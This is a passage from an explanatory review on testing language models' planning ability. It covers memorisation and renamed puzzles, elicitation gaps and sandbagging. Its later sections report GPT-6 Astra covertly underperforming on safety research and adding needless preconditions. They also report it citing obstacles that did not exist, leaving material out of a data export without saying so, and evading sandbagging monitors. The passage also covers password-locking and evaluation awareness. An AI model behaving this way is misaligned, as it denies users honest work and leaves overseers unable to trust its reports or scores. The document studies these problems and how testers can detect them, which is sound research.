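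Each model received the rules and the problem in a formal language, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes to avoid. It had one attempt per problem and could not use other software. A checking program accepted any valid plan, even if it was not the shortest. Three conventional planning programs, included for comparison, had 30 minutes per problem.

With ordinary names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems and the best conventional program, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231, still close to Scorpion Maidu, whose score does not depend on the names. GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152, DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, and GPT-4.1 from 20 to 0.

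Corrêa and colleagues also read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning on the disguised problems and found that the model often identified the puzzle anyway. It recognised Sokoban, for example, from rules about pushing things around a grid. It consistently identified the puzzle in four of the eight domains and never did in the other four.

| Domain | Did Gemini recognise it in disguise? | Gemini 3.1 Pro: ordinary → random names | GPT-5: ordinary → random names |
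|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Yes | 34 → 31 | 21 → 12 |
| Floortile (robots paint a floor) | Yes | 25 → 18 | 10 → 3 |
| Sokoban | Yes | 15 → 14 | 15 → 7 |
| Transport (vehicles deliver packages) | Yes | 30 → 34 | 27 → 21 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | No | 44 → 40 | 38 → 33 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | No | 36 → 35 | 35 → 28 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | No | 16 → 15 | 14 → 10 |
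| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | No | 45 → 44 | 45 → 38 |

When the puzzles were disguised, Gemini's total fell by seven both in the domains it recognised (from 104 to 97) and in those it did not (from 141 to 134). If it had relied on a remembered method for each puzzle, its total should have fallen more in the domains it did not recognise. This is good evidence that it could solve many problems without first identifying their type.

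This evidence is not conclusive, because a model can use a familiar pattern without naming the puzzle in its reasoning. Small differences may also be due to chance, since each model had only one attempt. For example, Gemini solved four more Transport problems after the renaming, although random names should not make a problem easier. Childsnack and Spanner have repetitive solutions, so a model could work out a sequence of steps from the rules and repeat it, which would not require much search even if the model was not relying on memory.

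GPT-5's successes, by contrast, fell by 41% in the four domains that Gemini recognised (from 73 to 43) and by 17% in the other four (from 132 to 109). We would expect this if GPT-5 had associated more solutions with the names in the first four domains. But those domains may also be harder to follow without meaningful names, and nobody reported which disguises GPT-5 recognised.

These results concern planning in text, because the models could reason at length before answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on the disguised problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536, so it may have failed some of them because it ran out of tokens. The results also don't show that its successes involved search, because in Blocksworld it often followed the recipe of moving everything to the table first.

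### Why do new names lower the score?

Random names make a problem harder to understand, so renaming can lower a model's score even on a puzzle it has never seen. A lower score after renaming is therefore weaker evidence of memorisation than it is often taken to be.

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) separated the difficulty of a problem's structure from the difficulty of understanding its names. The researchers took 40 Blocksworld problems and replaced a growing share of the action and relation names with meaningless ones, keeping the possible moves and the length of the shortest plan the same. They gave every version to Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model.

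| Share of names replaced | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

Replacing all the names did not change the structure of the problems, so a harder structure can't explain the drop from 27 solved problems to 16. With only 40 problems, the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals run from 52% to 80% with the original names and from 26% to 55% with all names replaced. The model attempted every problem, and its additional failures came from malformed actions and moves the rules did not allow.

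Debnath and colleagues attribute the drop to the meaning of the names. Their experiment doesn't show how the model used that meaning. Familiar names might have helped it recall solutions or keep track of which blocks it could move.

Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, offer evidence for the second explanation. They trained a small language model to invent names that would make other models fail. In a simple task where an agent must reach a particular object in a grid, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 97% of the time with the original names, 94% with random English words and 29% with the invented names. The researchers then asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out what each invented name meant. Its answers were mostly right, even for the sets of names it had failed with, and it planned well once the researchers had rewritten the problems using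 its translations.

So DeepSeek-R1 could plan in this task and understand the names, but struggled to do both at once. This may also be why the dictionary helped GPT-4 so little in Mystery Blocksworld, since GPT-4 had to translate and plan in the same answer.

*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) reports another result, which is harder to explain by a difficulty with reading. Models did far worse on a renamed version of Blocksworld when they had to plan for themselves, but the new names did little harm when they only had to describe the problem in a formal language for a planning program. The paper suggests that the models had memorised some of the domain. The extra difficulty of planning with strange names could also explain the difference, because a model can copy an unfamiliar name into a formal description without keeping track of its consequences over twenty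 moves.

Obfuscation is more informative when a model succeeds than when it fails. Success with newly invented names shows that the model doesn't need the familiar ones. Failure could mean that the model had relied on memory, or that it can plan but the new names made the puzzle too hard.

### Planning or memory?

Contamination can lead to two opposite mistakes. A tester may conclude that a model plans when it has only recalled solutions or applied a recipe. A developer who wants to show that a model does not plan may dismiss a high score as memory when the model did look ahead, and outsiders can rarely refute this because they don't know what was in the training data.

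A model that has practised a type of puzzle may still plan when it solves one. The Sokoban networks studied by Bush and colleagues and by Taufeeque and colleagues were trained on Sokoban, and this training taught them to form internal plans. A developer who says that a model has "seen this before" therefore has to explain whether it learned particular solutions, a recipe or a way of planning. The number of possible problems can be large enough to rule out stored solutions, but it can't rule out the other two.

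A model's mistakes can help distinguish these possibilities. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), researchers trained a model to plan in Blocksworld, then tested it on a disguised version with new names. It solved none of the problems and tended to ignore the new names, answering with ordinary Blocksworld actions that did not exist in the puzzle. A model working from the rules in the prompt would be unlikely to do this.

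A tester can provoke such mistakes by changing a rule on which a famous solution depends. Suppose the table in Blocksworld has room for only three towers. With five blocks, the usual recipe then leads to an illegal move, because it puts all five on the table. A model that plans from the rules can instead stack some of the blocks out of the way. If a model succeeds on many such variations, each changing a different rule, it is less likely to be relying on remembered recipes.

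The tester can also invent new domains. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) introduced two, one about assigning internet traffic to servers and one about moving hospital patients between beds. Four older models without special training in reasoning did not do systematically worse on these than on Blocksworld, Logistics and Gripper, a domain about carrying balls. This could mean that familiarity helped little, or that shorter plans made up for the lack of it. The shortest solutions took 2 to 11 steps in the new domains and 9 to 63 in Logistics.

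A fair comparison needs familiar and unfamiliar problems of similar difficulty. Debnath and colleagues found that an established formula can help rank problems by difficulty. It estimates the length of a plan as if no action ever undid the effect of another. Across three domains, its rankings agreed closely with rankings by the actual length of the shortest plans, with an average correlation of 0.93 (1 would be perfect agreement). A tester could use the formula to match old and new problems before comparing scores.

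Unlike outsiders, developers can search the training data for the test problems. They can also train a comparable model without a particular type of puzzle and see whether it can still solve that type, although this would be expensive for a large model. At the very least, a developer who attributes a high score to memory should be able to predict which new problems the model will fail. If the developer predicts that the model will fail when the table has room for only three towers, and it succeeds, that is evidence against the memory explanation.

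### Tests as training material

Contamination can be deliberate. A test that can generate unlimited problems and check the answers automatically is also a convenient source of training data. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) used PlanBench's method to generate 9,132 Blocksworld problems and reserved 30% for testing, which left about 6,400 for training. This is a reasonable way to study how models learn from mistakes, but a high Blocksworld score from a model trained this way is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar puzzle.

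Developers can optimise for disguised problems too. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) reports a large gain on Mystery Blocksworld from a new training method and presents this as a sign that the method does not just exploit familiar names. That inference gets weaker as a disguise becomes well known, because developers may choose the training methods that score best on the disguised problems, even if they never train on them.

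Testers can publish how they construct their puzzles but keep the particular rules and names secret until the test. This protects the first test better than later ones, because if testers use the model through its developer's service, the developer receives every problem and could train the next model on it.

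## How far below a model's ability can an ordinary test score fall?

Too little effort in testing can make a model look like a worse planner than it is, whereas contamination can have the opposite effect. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the best score it could get with better prompting, tools, sampling or training. A gap can exist even when the tester is honest and the model performs as well as it can under the test conditions, and deliberate underperformance by the model widens it. The gap matters most when a test finds no worrying ability, because a weak testing effort can produce that result.

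### Prompt wording

*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested how much prompting affects models' performance on the 8-puzzle, a three-by-three grid with eight numbered tiles and one empty space. The player slides tiles into the space until the numbers are in order. There are 181,440 solvable positions, and the hardest need 31 moves. Four models attempted the same 50 random positions without running code, and each had to give its complete list of moves.

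The first prompt contained only the rules. The second added three worked examples that showed the board after every move. The third showed the same three examples solved by a simple search procedure, guided by how far the tiles were from their correct places. GPT-5-Thinking solved 8% of the puzzles with the first prompt, 22% with the second and 30% with the third. A tester who used only the first prompt would have reported about a quarter of the best score.

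The same prompts did not help the other models. GPT-5-mini also solved 8% with the rules alone, but did worse with the examples and more often gave up or asked for clarification. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle with the rules alone and none with the examples. So testers have to look for good prompts for each model separately.

### Answer format

A model can also lose marks because its answer is in the wrong form. In *Caliper* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 63.2% of questions about cause and effect when it replied directly. When the prompt asked for structured reasoning, its score fell to 16.8%, but 70.1% of its outputs were invalid, so most of the drop came from unusable answers.

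The best answer format can depend on the subject. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) first reported that further training had made models 3.0 percentage points worse at commonsense questions. The paper withdrew that claim after the further-trained models scored 1.7 points better than the original when answering the same 300 questions with a single letter. On logic questions, however, single-letter answers lowered the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

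The test format can lower a model's score below its ability, especially in tests of internal search, which must prevent the model from writing anything before it answers. A tester can check for this by including puzzles that need only one step. If the model fails those too, its failures on four-step puzzles are weak evidence about its ability to look ahead.

### Token budget

Most tests limit how many tokens a model may use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) raised these limits far above their usual levels. The study comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Six models could submit as many answers as they liked, and a problem counted as solved if any answer was right, so some of the gains below come from extra tries. In these runs, the models received no feedback on whether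 their answers were correct.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 8.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

To judge whether a limit is high enough, the researchers compared the score y at the limit with the score at half the limit:

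g = (y(limit) − y(limit/2)) / log₁₀ 2.

The quantity g estimates how many points the score would gain from ten times as many tokens. If a model scores 60% with 5 million tokens and 63% with 10 million, g is about 10, so the token limit is still lowering its score. McFadyen and colleagues treat values below 1 as a plateau, but they warn that the test's other restrictions may cause a plateau.

A fixed token limit lowers scores most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how long a cybersecurity task can be, in hours of skilled human work, for a model to still complete it 80% of the time. For the best models, this length rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million.

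Lookahead puzzles have the same problem, because deeper puzzles usually require the model to write more. Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 tokens of reasoning per step in Blocksworld. A 20,000-token cap would have stopped it at about 425 steps, and a tester might have mistaken that for the limit of its planning ability.

### A hundred attempts at one puzzle

The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, can be high even when p is tiny. For a model that succeeds 2% of the time, 100 attempts give

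1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87.

So the model will probably solve the puzzle at least once in 100 attempts, even though it almost always fails on a single attempt. With only ten attempts, the tester would have an 82% chance of seeing no successes.

By the same arithmetic, a tester who sees n failures and no successes can rule out only success rates above about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A hundred failures rule out rates above about 3%, and it takes about 3,000 failures to rule out rates above 0.1%. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) drew at least 16,384 answers per problem for this reason.

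The formula applies to one puzzle at a time. Suppose a model solves half the puzzles in a test 4% of the time and can never solve the others. Its average success rate is 2%, but 100 attempts at each puzzle will raise its score to only about 49%, not the 87% that the formula gives for a 2% success rate. The same effect appears in *CUA-SWE* (2026), where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 11 of 29 game-programming tasks (37.9%) on its first attempt. If every task had been equally hard, three attempts would have raised this to about 76%. The model reached only 62.1%, because it completed some tasks every time and never completed others.

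Repeated attempts also help a model that guesses. In the graph with 81 routes and one goal, a player that picks routes at random has a 71% chance of finding the goal at least once in 100 attempts. The tester should therefore compare the model with a random player that gets the same number of attempts.

Whether one success in 100 counts as an ability also depends on whether anyone can recognise the success. In *ScaleDiag* (2026), models had to point to the right place on a screen. The share of items with at least one correct answer in eight attempts was 5 to 11 percentage points higher than the share that a single standard answer got right, but an automatic rule for choosing among the eight gained almost nothing. Someone with a list of moves for the 8-puzzle can check it in seconds, but a robot that has to drive through a maze to check its route may get only one attempt.

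### Feedback

When a model failed an 8-puzzle, Schepanowski and Ling let it try up to three more times. Each time, it continued from the last valid position it had reached, which a checking program identified. In one version of the experiment, the model received only that position. In another, it was also told what had gone wrong. In the version with the most help, it was told the length of the shortest solution too, which a search program had calculated.

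With the search-style prompt and the most generous feedback, GPT-5-Thinking's success rate rose from 30% to 68%. Its solutions averaged 49 moves when 21 would have been enough, and each took about 24 minutes. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro both peaked at 18%, which they reached without any explanation of their mistakes, so extra attempts and saved progress seem to have helped them most.

In the final experiment, the models got a different kind of help. They chose one move at a time from a list of legal moves, and a program updated the board. None of them solved any puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position every time, and GPT-5-mini mostly wandered until it reached the limit of 50 moves. Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan badly even when they don't have to work out which moves are legal.

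But GPT-5-Thinking had solved up to 30% of the same puzzles by writing out all the moves at once, so a tester who used only the new procedure, on which it scored zero, would have badly underestimated it. The new procedure may have made planning harder, because each request contained only the current board, the legal moves and the previous move. The model had no record of any plan it had made earlier and couldn't tell whether the same board had come up several moves before.

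A model can also generate its own feedback. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro write a plan, check it and try again if it found a mistake, up to ten times. On the 600 Blocksworld problems from PlanBench, its success rate rose from 49.8% to 89.3% when it judged each plan by a majority vote of five checks. Using a perfect checking program instead raised the rate only to 91.5%. On a disguised version of Blocksworld, self-critique raised the success rate from 22.3% to 37.8%.

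Earlier researchers had found that self-critique did little for planning. The wording of the request for critique may partly explain this, because the benefit almost disappeared as Bohnet and colleagues removed instructions from their prompt. Without any critique, the model solved about 56% of these 1,000 problems.

| Instructions for checking the plan | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Rules of Blocksworld, a three-step procedure and an order to verify each action | 79.5% |
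| The same, without the rules | 74.4% |
| Only the order to verify each action | 64.0% |
| A general request to verify the plan step by step | 57.5% |

### Tools that do the planning

La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, combined language models with a conventional planning program. As in the second SokoBench experiment, the model describes the problem in a formal language (PDDL), and the program finds every plan. The model can use error reports to correct its description, in up to four rounds. On four sets of PlanBench problems, this method raised GPT-5-mini's average success rate from 76.6% to 91.6%.

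The gain of 15 percentage points therefore shows that GPT-5-mini is better at describing these problems than at solving them unaided, but it doesn't reveal any hidden ability to plan. The pipeline can also make results worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% of Sokoban corridors 90 to 100 squares long on its own, but 20% with the pipeline.

The scores without the pipeline also look like an elicitation problem. GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% on the PlanBench sets, while GPT-5.4, a newer model, averaged only about 28% on the same sets. GPT-5.4 seems unlikely to be that much worse at planning. It may have reasoned less before answering, or the prompt may have suited it badly. A language model graded the plans, and its scores for the same GPT-5.4 results varied by up to 12 points on one task, but that is too little to explain the gap.

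A gain from tools such as a planning program counts if the question is what a user could accomplish with the model, because the user can install the program too, but not if the question is whether the model itself plans. Smaller hints can also raise scores without showing greater ability. *STaD* (2026) gave models some of the intermediate results they needed and noted that the higher scores did "not reflect improved model capability", though they did show where the models had gone wrong. The length of the shortest solution to an 8-puzzle is a similar hint, because a program had to search to find it. A gain from self-critique does count as the model's own, because the model wrote both the plans and the criticism.

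A test of internal search has to exclude tools and written reasoning, but the tester can still try many prompts, add filler tokens or repeat the problem.

### Further training

A tester with enough access can also train the model on similar problems. This may reveal an ability that no prompt brings out, but it may also create a new one. Transformers that failed on path-star graphs after ordinary training could solve them after a different kind of training, but this doesn't mean that they could already solve them before. Training can also teach a narrow skill. For example, the model that Belcamino and colleagues trained could plan only in familiar domains.

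A tester could limit this ambiguity by training the model only on the easiest puzzles. The tester could teach it to name the first move immediately in one-step puzzles, then test it on four-step puzzles. If its score on the four-step puzzles rises sharply after a few examples, the model probably already had the ability and needed practice with the format.

### Why a score is a lower bound

A model's score depends on the prompt, budget, attempts and training used in the test. Its ability is the highest score it would get with any permitted combination of these. A tester can try only some combinations, so the best score they find can't exceed the model's ability and may fall below it. A score therefore shows that the model can do at least that well, but a low score doesn't rule out a better result with another combination. According to *The Elicitation Game*, researchers have sometimes brought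 out hidden abilities in models long after their release.

Even the lower bound can be too high if the tester picks the best of many noisy results. Suppose the model's true success rate is 30% with each of 20 prompts. On a test of 50 puzzles, a score typically varies by about 6.5 percentage points through chance. If the 20 results vary independently, the highest will be about 42% on average. The tester can avoid this by choosing a prompt on one set of puzzles and reporting its score on another.

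### What testers should report

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, gives a checklist for researchers. They should set a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test problems out of the material they use for tuning, fix obvious failures, try every prompting technique that could help, and record the methods that didn't work. AISI mentions evidence that such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

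McFadyen and colleagues want testers to report scores across a range of token budgets and to state how many submissions and what feedback they allowed. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, testers should say so. AISI did this when it tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on simulated computer networks, reporting that performance was still improving at its limit of 100 million tokens and would probably improve further with more.

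For a planning test, a useful statement might read: "We tried 40 prompts on 200 practice puzzles and used the best one on 500 new puzzles. The model had to name the first move immediately, without tools or feedback. We allowed 100 attempts per puzzle, tested five amounts of filler, and trained a copy of the model on 1,000 one-step puzzles." Readers can then see what the testers tried and left out. The results should appear next to those of a guesser with the same number of attempts. Publishing a sample of failed answers would also help, since a wrong move and an unreadable answer need different fixes.

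### How much effort is enough?

A developer might reply that testers can't try everything, so they need to try only what a realistic user would. If solving a puzzle takes thousands of attempts and nobody would pay for them, the ability makes little practical difference. AISI's protocol similarly accounts for how much skill, knowledge and computing power different malicious users would have. Some evidence also suggests that extra effort eventually stops improving results. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance levels off beyond a certain number of tokens for models from every period it examined.

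This is a reasonable way to set a budget for a test of practical risk, but the budget will go out of date. In the same analysis, the largest useful budget has grown over time, and AISI expects falling prices to let more users afford bigger budgets. The number of users also matters. If 10,000 people each try once to do something that the model manages 2% of the time, about 200 will succeed without any special effort.

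A claim about internal search concerns the computation inside the model, not what users can get out of it. A network that compares several routes but usually chooses the wrong one is still searching, even if no user would put in enough effort to get useful plans from it. Testing with the effort a realistic user would make can therefore justify the claim that users are unlikely to get useful plans from the model, but not the claim that it doesn't search.

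## Do models underperform on purpose, and can testers tell?

Even a thorough tester will record a low score if the model is holding back. This is called sandbagging, or strategic underperformance on an evaluation. The model could do better under the test's conditions, but a low score serves its own purpose or that of the people who trained or instructed it.

A model can also underperform without doing so on purpose, as Leela's network did when it represented a winning sacrifice but played a quieter move. The network receives only a chess position, so it can't recognise a test or fail one deliberately. But a tester who sees only the moves can't tell whether a failure was deliberate.

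### Where the decision to fail comes from

In the simplest case, a person tells the model to do badly. The instruction can be in a system prompt, which is text that a developer places before the user's messages and that an outside tester may never see. The model has to understand the instruction and find a way to do worse, but it doesn't have to recognise the test for itself.

In the best-known early demonstration, van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that leading models could do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their general performance (recounted in Cacioli, 2026, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*). Whoever controlled a model could therefore influence its score on a safety test.

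A developer can also train a model to underperform. In password-locking, the model learns to answer badly unless the prompt contains a password. It doesn't need to reason about tests to do this. Researchers like password-locked models because they can supply the password and measure what the model can do. A dishonest developer could train a model to fail particular tests, much as some carmakers programmed cars to detect emissions tests.

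Training can produce the same behaviour by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, mention two ways this could happen. A developer may try to remove a dangerous ability but only suppress it. A developer may also train a model to stop refusing requests, and the model may learn to comply badly because the training penalises only open refusals.

The most demanding case is a model that chooses to underperform. It must recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), work out which result would serve its purpose, and fail in a way that looks natural, without revealing its intent in its chain of thought. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report considers the possibility that a model might do this to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces.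 This would be the deceptive alignment that Hubinger and colleagues described, occurring in a test.

Evaluation awareness can raise or lower a model's score, depending on which behaviour the model thinks the test rewards. OpenAI has pointed out that a model may correctly recognise an alignment test and still misjudge this. A model that thinks the tester wants a high score has reason to try harder.

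A model that lowers its score now to gain something later is acting on a prediction about the future. If it worked out this strategy itself, it has planned, at least in text. A model that can't plan at all therefore can't choose to sandbag, so chosen sandbagging is a worry only with models for which a finding of no planning would be wrong. This reasoning doesn't cover sandbagging that a model was instructed or trained to do, because people did the planning in those cases.

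### Planning tests are easy to recognise

Few users ask a chatbot to find a path through 30 shuffled links between numbered nodes, or to explain the effects of an action called "k7q". Even fewer ask for only the first node of the path. A test of internal search looks especially artificial because the tester has to forbid written reasoning and may add a row of dots before the answer.

The standard puzzles are also well known. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised Sokoban and Blocksworld even after Corrêa and colleagues had replaced all the names with random strings. A model that can identify the puzzle can probably infer that it is taking a test, since these puzzles appear mostly in research papers and benchmarks.

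Testers could instead disguise the puzzle as an ordinary task. A path-star graph might become a request to route a parcel through a list of depots, with one van leaving for each region. According to Kumari, Anthropic has similarly been making its evaluations more realistic by starting from real internal transcripts and using realistic infrastructure.

But realism conflicts with the precautions against contamination. Random names keep a model from relying on familiar phrases, but they also make the problem look artificial. A parcel problem looks natural partly because the training data contains many others like it. Realistic details also make it harder for the tester to calculate the best plan, because a model may reasonably account for traffic or opening hours that the tester never considered. A tester may therefore need both an abstract version and a realistic one. If several models score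 similarly on the abstract version but one does much better than the others on the realistic version, the tester should be suspicious of that model.

### How often do models notice a test?

The usual measure is how often a model says in its reasoning or answer that it may be in a test. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of cases in one set of tests, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*.

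OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that replayed 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, with simulated responses from the tools the model used. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these simulations, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models doing real work.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found much higher rates in its own scenarios, where Astra mentioned being in an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest level of reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the second-highest level. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, given these rates and the short testing period.

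The trend seems to have continued. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's system card as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed "more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra".

These percentages depend heavily on the tests, so Anthropic's 13% and Apollo's 41% are not comparable. They also count only what a model writes down. According to Kumari, Anthropic's Risk Report acknowledges that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe and that current measures of awareness are imperfect.

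OpenAI also measured how realistic its simulations were without relying on the tested model's own reports. It gave a second model pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked it to identify the real one. The second model picked Astra's simulated transcript as the real one 42.6% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart, so these simulations were fairly convincing. A tester could do the same with planning problems by mixing them with real requests and asking a model to pick out the tests. A bare path-star graph would probably be easy to pick out.

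There is some direct evidence that a model's awareness of being tested can change what it does. Anthropic found features in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that seemed to represent fake or suspicious content. When researchers suppressed them, the model mentioned tests less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more. Anthropic suspected a fairly harmless cause, that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles. The experiment didn't test problem-solving, so it doesn't show that awareness lowers scores on puzzles.

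Claims that awareness of being tested has lowered capability scores are more speculative. OpenAI's biology tests showed little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while one outside evaluator found large improvements. Mowshowitz's best explanation is that the model detected that it was being tested and was "effectively sandbagging", whether or not it made a conscious choice. But the evaluators used different tests, and another outside evaluator found both improvements and regressions. Differences in how hard the tests were and how well they drew out the model's abilities could explain the conflicting results just as well.

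### GPT-6 Astra and safety research

In a November 2026 report, OpenAI documented a clearer case of hidden underperformance, which occurred when its own researchers used GPT-6 Astra for AI safety work. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026) quotes the report at length, and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news article, gives further figures.

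The researchers noticed that Astra added unnecessary preconditions, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. One project to evaluate sabotage by models made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

OpenAI built a coding test to check these impressions. Each task came in two versions that differed only in their variable and function names, comments and documentation, so that one looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. A hidden list of criteria measured how much of the work Astra completed. Astra met about 10% of the criteria on the safety versions and 16% on the capability versions.

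GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap on the same comparison. This is an important control because new names can make a problem harder for reasons unrelated to motive, as they did in Blocksworld. If the safety wording were just harder to follow, it should have hindered Sol too.

OpenAI then removed several kinds of run from the comparison to see what accounted for the gap.

| Runs included | Gap in percentage points |
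|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| No explicit refusals | 5 |
| Also no stated decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also no expression of ethical doubt, however brief | 0.75 |

Most of the gap therefore came from runs in which Astra neither refused nor wrote that it would hold back. The last row links the gap to ethical doubt but doesn't prove that doubt caused it. Astra may have voiced doubts mostly on particular tasks and done badly on those for another reason. Still, an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half, as one would expect if excessive caution were responsible.

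Astra also withheld help in everyday use. In 0.25% of requests from OpenAI's staff about safety and alignment, its chain of thought contained a decision to withhold help without telling the user. The rate was 0.11% for requests about capabilities. IT之家 describes one case in which a researcher asked for a data export that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention this in its summary.

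Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, wrote that "we don't have evidence that the underperformance was strategic". He thought a simpler explanation was that Astra considers such tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse openly. IT之家 reports that OpenAI searched a large number of Astra's chains of thought and found no sign that the model was trying to hide its abilities, influence decisions about deployment or strategically obstruct safety research. OpenAI could not rule out motives that Astra never wrote down.

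The history of the behaviour also suggests that it came from training. The gap grew from close to zero at the start of Astra's reinforcement learning to 6 points by the end. In some tests, one of the automated graders used in that training rated covert underperformance more favourably than open refusal or full completion. OpenAI has not established that this grader caused the problem. Another experiment linked the behaviour to a set of examples used in an earlier kind of training, but it didn't establish the cause either.

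On this evidence, Astra learned to underperform covertly, probably by accident, and nobody has shown that it had a strategy. That is reassuring about its motives, but its test scores could still be misleading. A model that covertly does less on problems it treats as dubious will score below its real ability, and it might well treat a test for dangerous planning as dubious.

Earlier checks had not revealed the problem. Before Astra's release, AISI tested it in a simulated AI company and found no unprompted sabotage of safety research. AISI was looking for sabotage, not a modest drop in completed work, which is hard to notice without a matched task for comparison.

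OpenAI's test measured coding, but its design would also suit a planning test. A tester could give a model the same graph twice, presented once as a planning evaluation and once as a routine delivery problem. The tester would also give both versions to several other models as a control. If only one model does worse on the version that mentions an evaluation, it may be holding back. The tester could conclude less from equal scores, because a model that recognises both versions as tests could hold back equally on both.

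### Reading the chain of thought

If a model decides to underperform, it may write this in its reasoning, which a second model can search for such statements. This matters because, according to OpenAI's system card, a monitor can't easily distinguish deliberate underperformance from a lack of ability using the model's actions alone.

The method works less well on newer models. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, Astra could do so without alerting monitors built to detect sandbagging. Transformer quotes OpenAI's conclusion that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". OpenAI's monitors also did not flag most of the affected sessions in Astra's safety research as misaligned, even though Astra had not been instructed to hide anything.

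OpenAI reports that Astra can also complete a much wider range of tasks without a chain of thought than earlier models could, even when the task requires an immediate numerical answer. AISI's results suggest that the length of task a model can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. This increases the need for tests of internal search, but it also makes sandbagging on them harder to detect, because such tests forbid written reasoning and a monitor has nothing to read.

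### Worse than guessing

Clinical psychologists face a related problem with patients who may be faking an impairment. One of their methods uses questions with two possible answers. A patient who truly can't remember has to guess and should get about half right. If a patient scores far below half, they must know many of the answers to avoid them.

With n questions and k options each, a guesser gets n/k right on average, and the standard deviation is

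√(n × (1/k) × (1 − 1/k)).

Random guessing on 100 two-choice questions gives an average of 50 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 5. A score of 35 is therefore three standard deviations below chance, and fewer than two guessers in a thousand would do that badly.

The test catches only people who overdo it. Suppose someone knows a share s of the answers, deliberately misses a share a of those and guesses the rest. Their expected score is

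s(1 − a) + (1 − s)/k,

which is below the guessing rate of 1/k only if a is greater than 1 − 1/k. With two options, they have to miss more than half of the questions they know. A person who knows 80% of the answers and misses exactly half of them will score 0.4 + 0.1 = 50%, just like a guesser. With ten options, they would have to miss more than 90%. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, notes that below-chance scores are rare even among people who are faking, so clinicians combine several tests.

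Cacioli tried the method on three small language models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered ten-option questions in physics, law, psychology and economics, 500 in each subject, without writing out their reasoning. One prompt told them to underperform deliberately and act like a much weaker model. The lowest score for any combination of model and subject was 15.6%, so none of the 12 fell below the 10% expected from random guessing.

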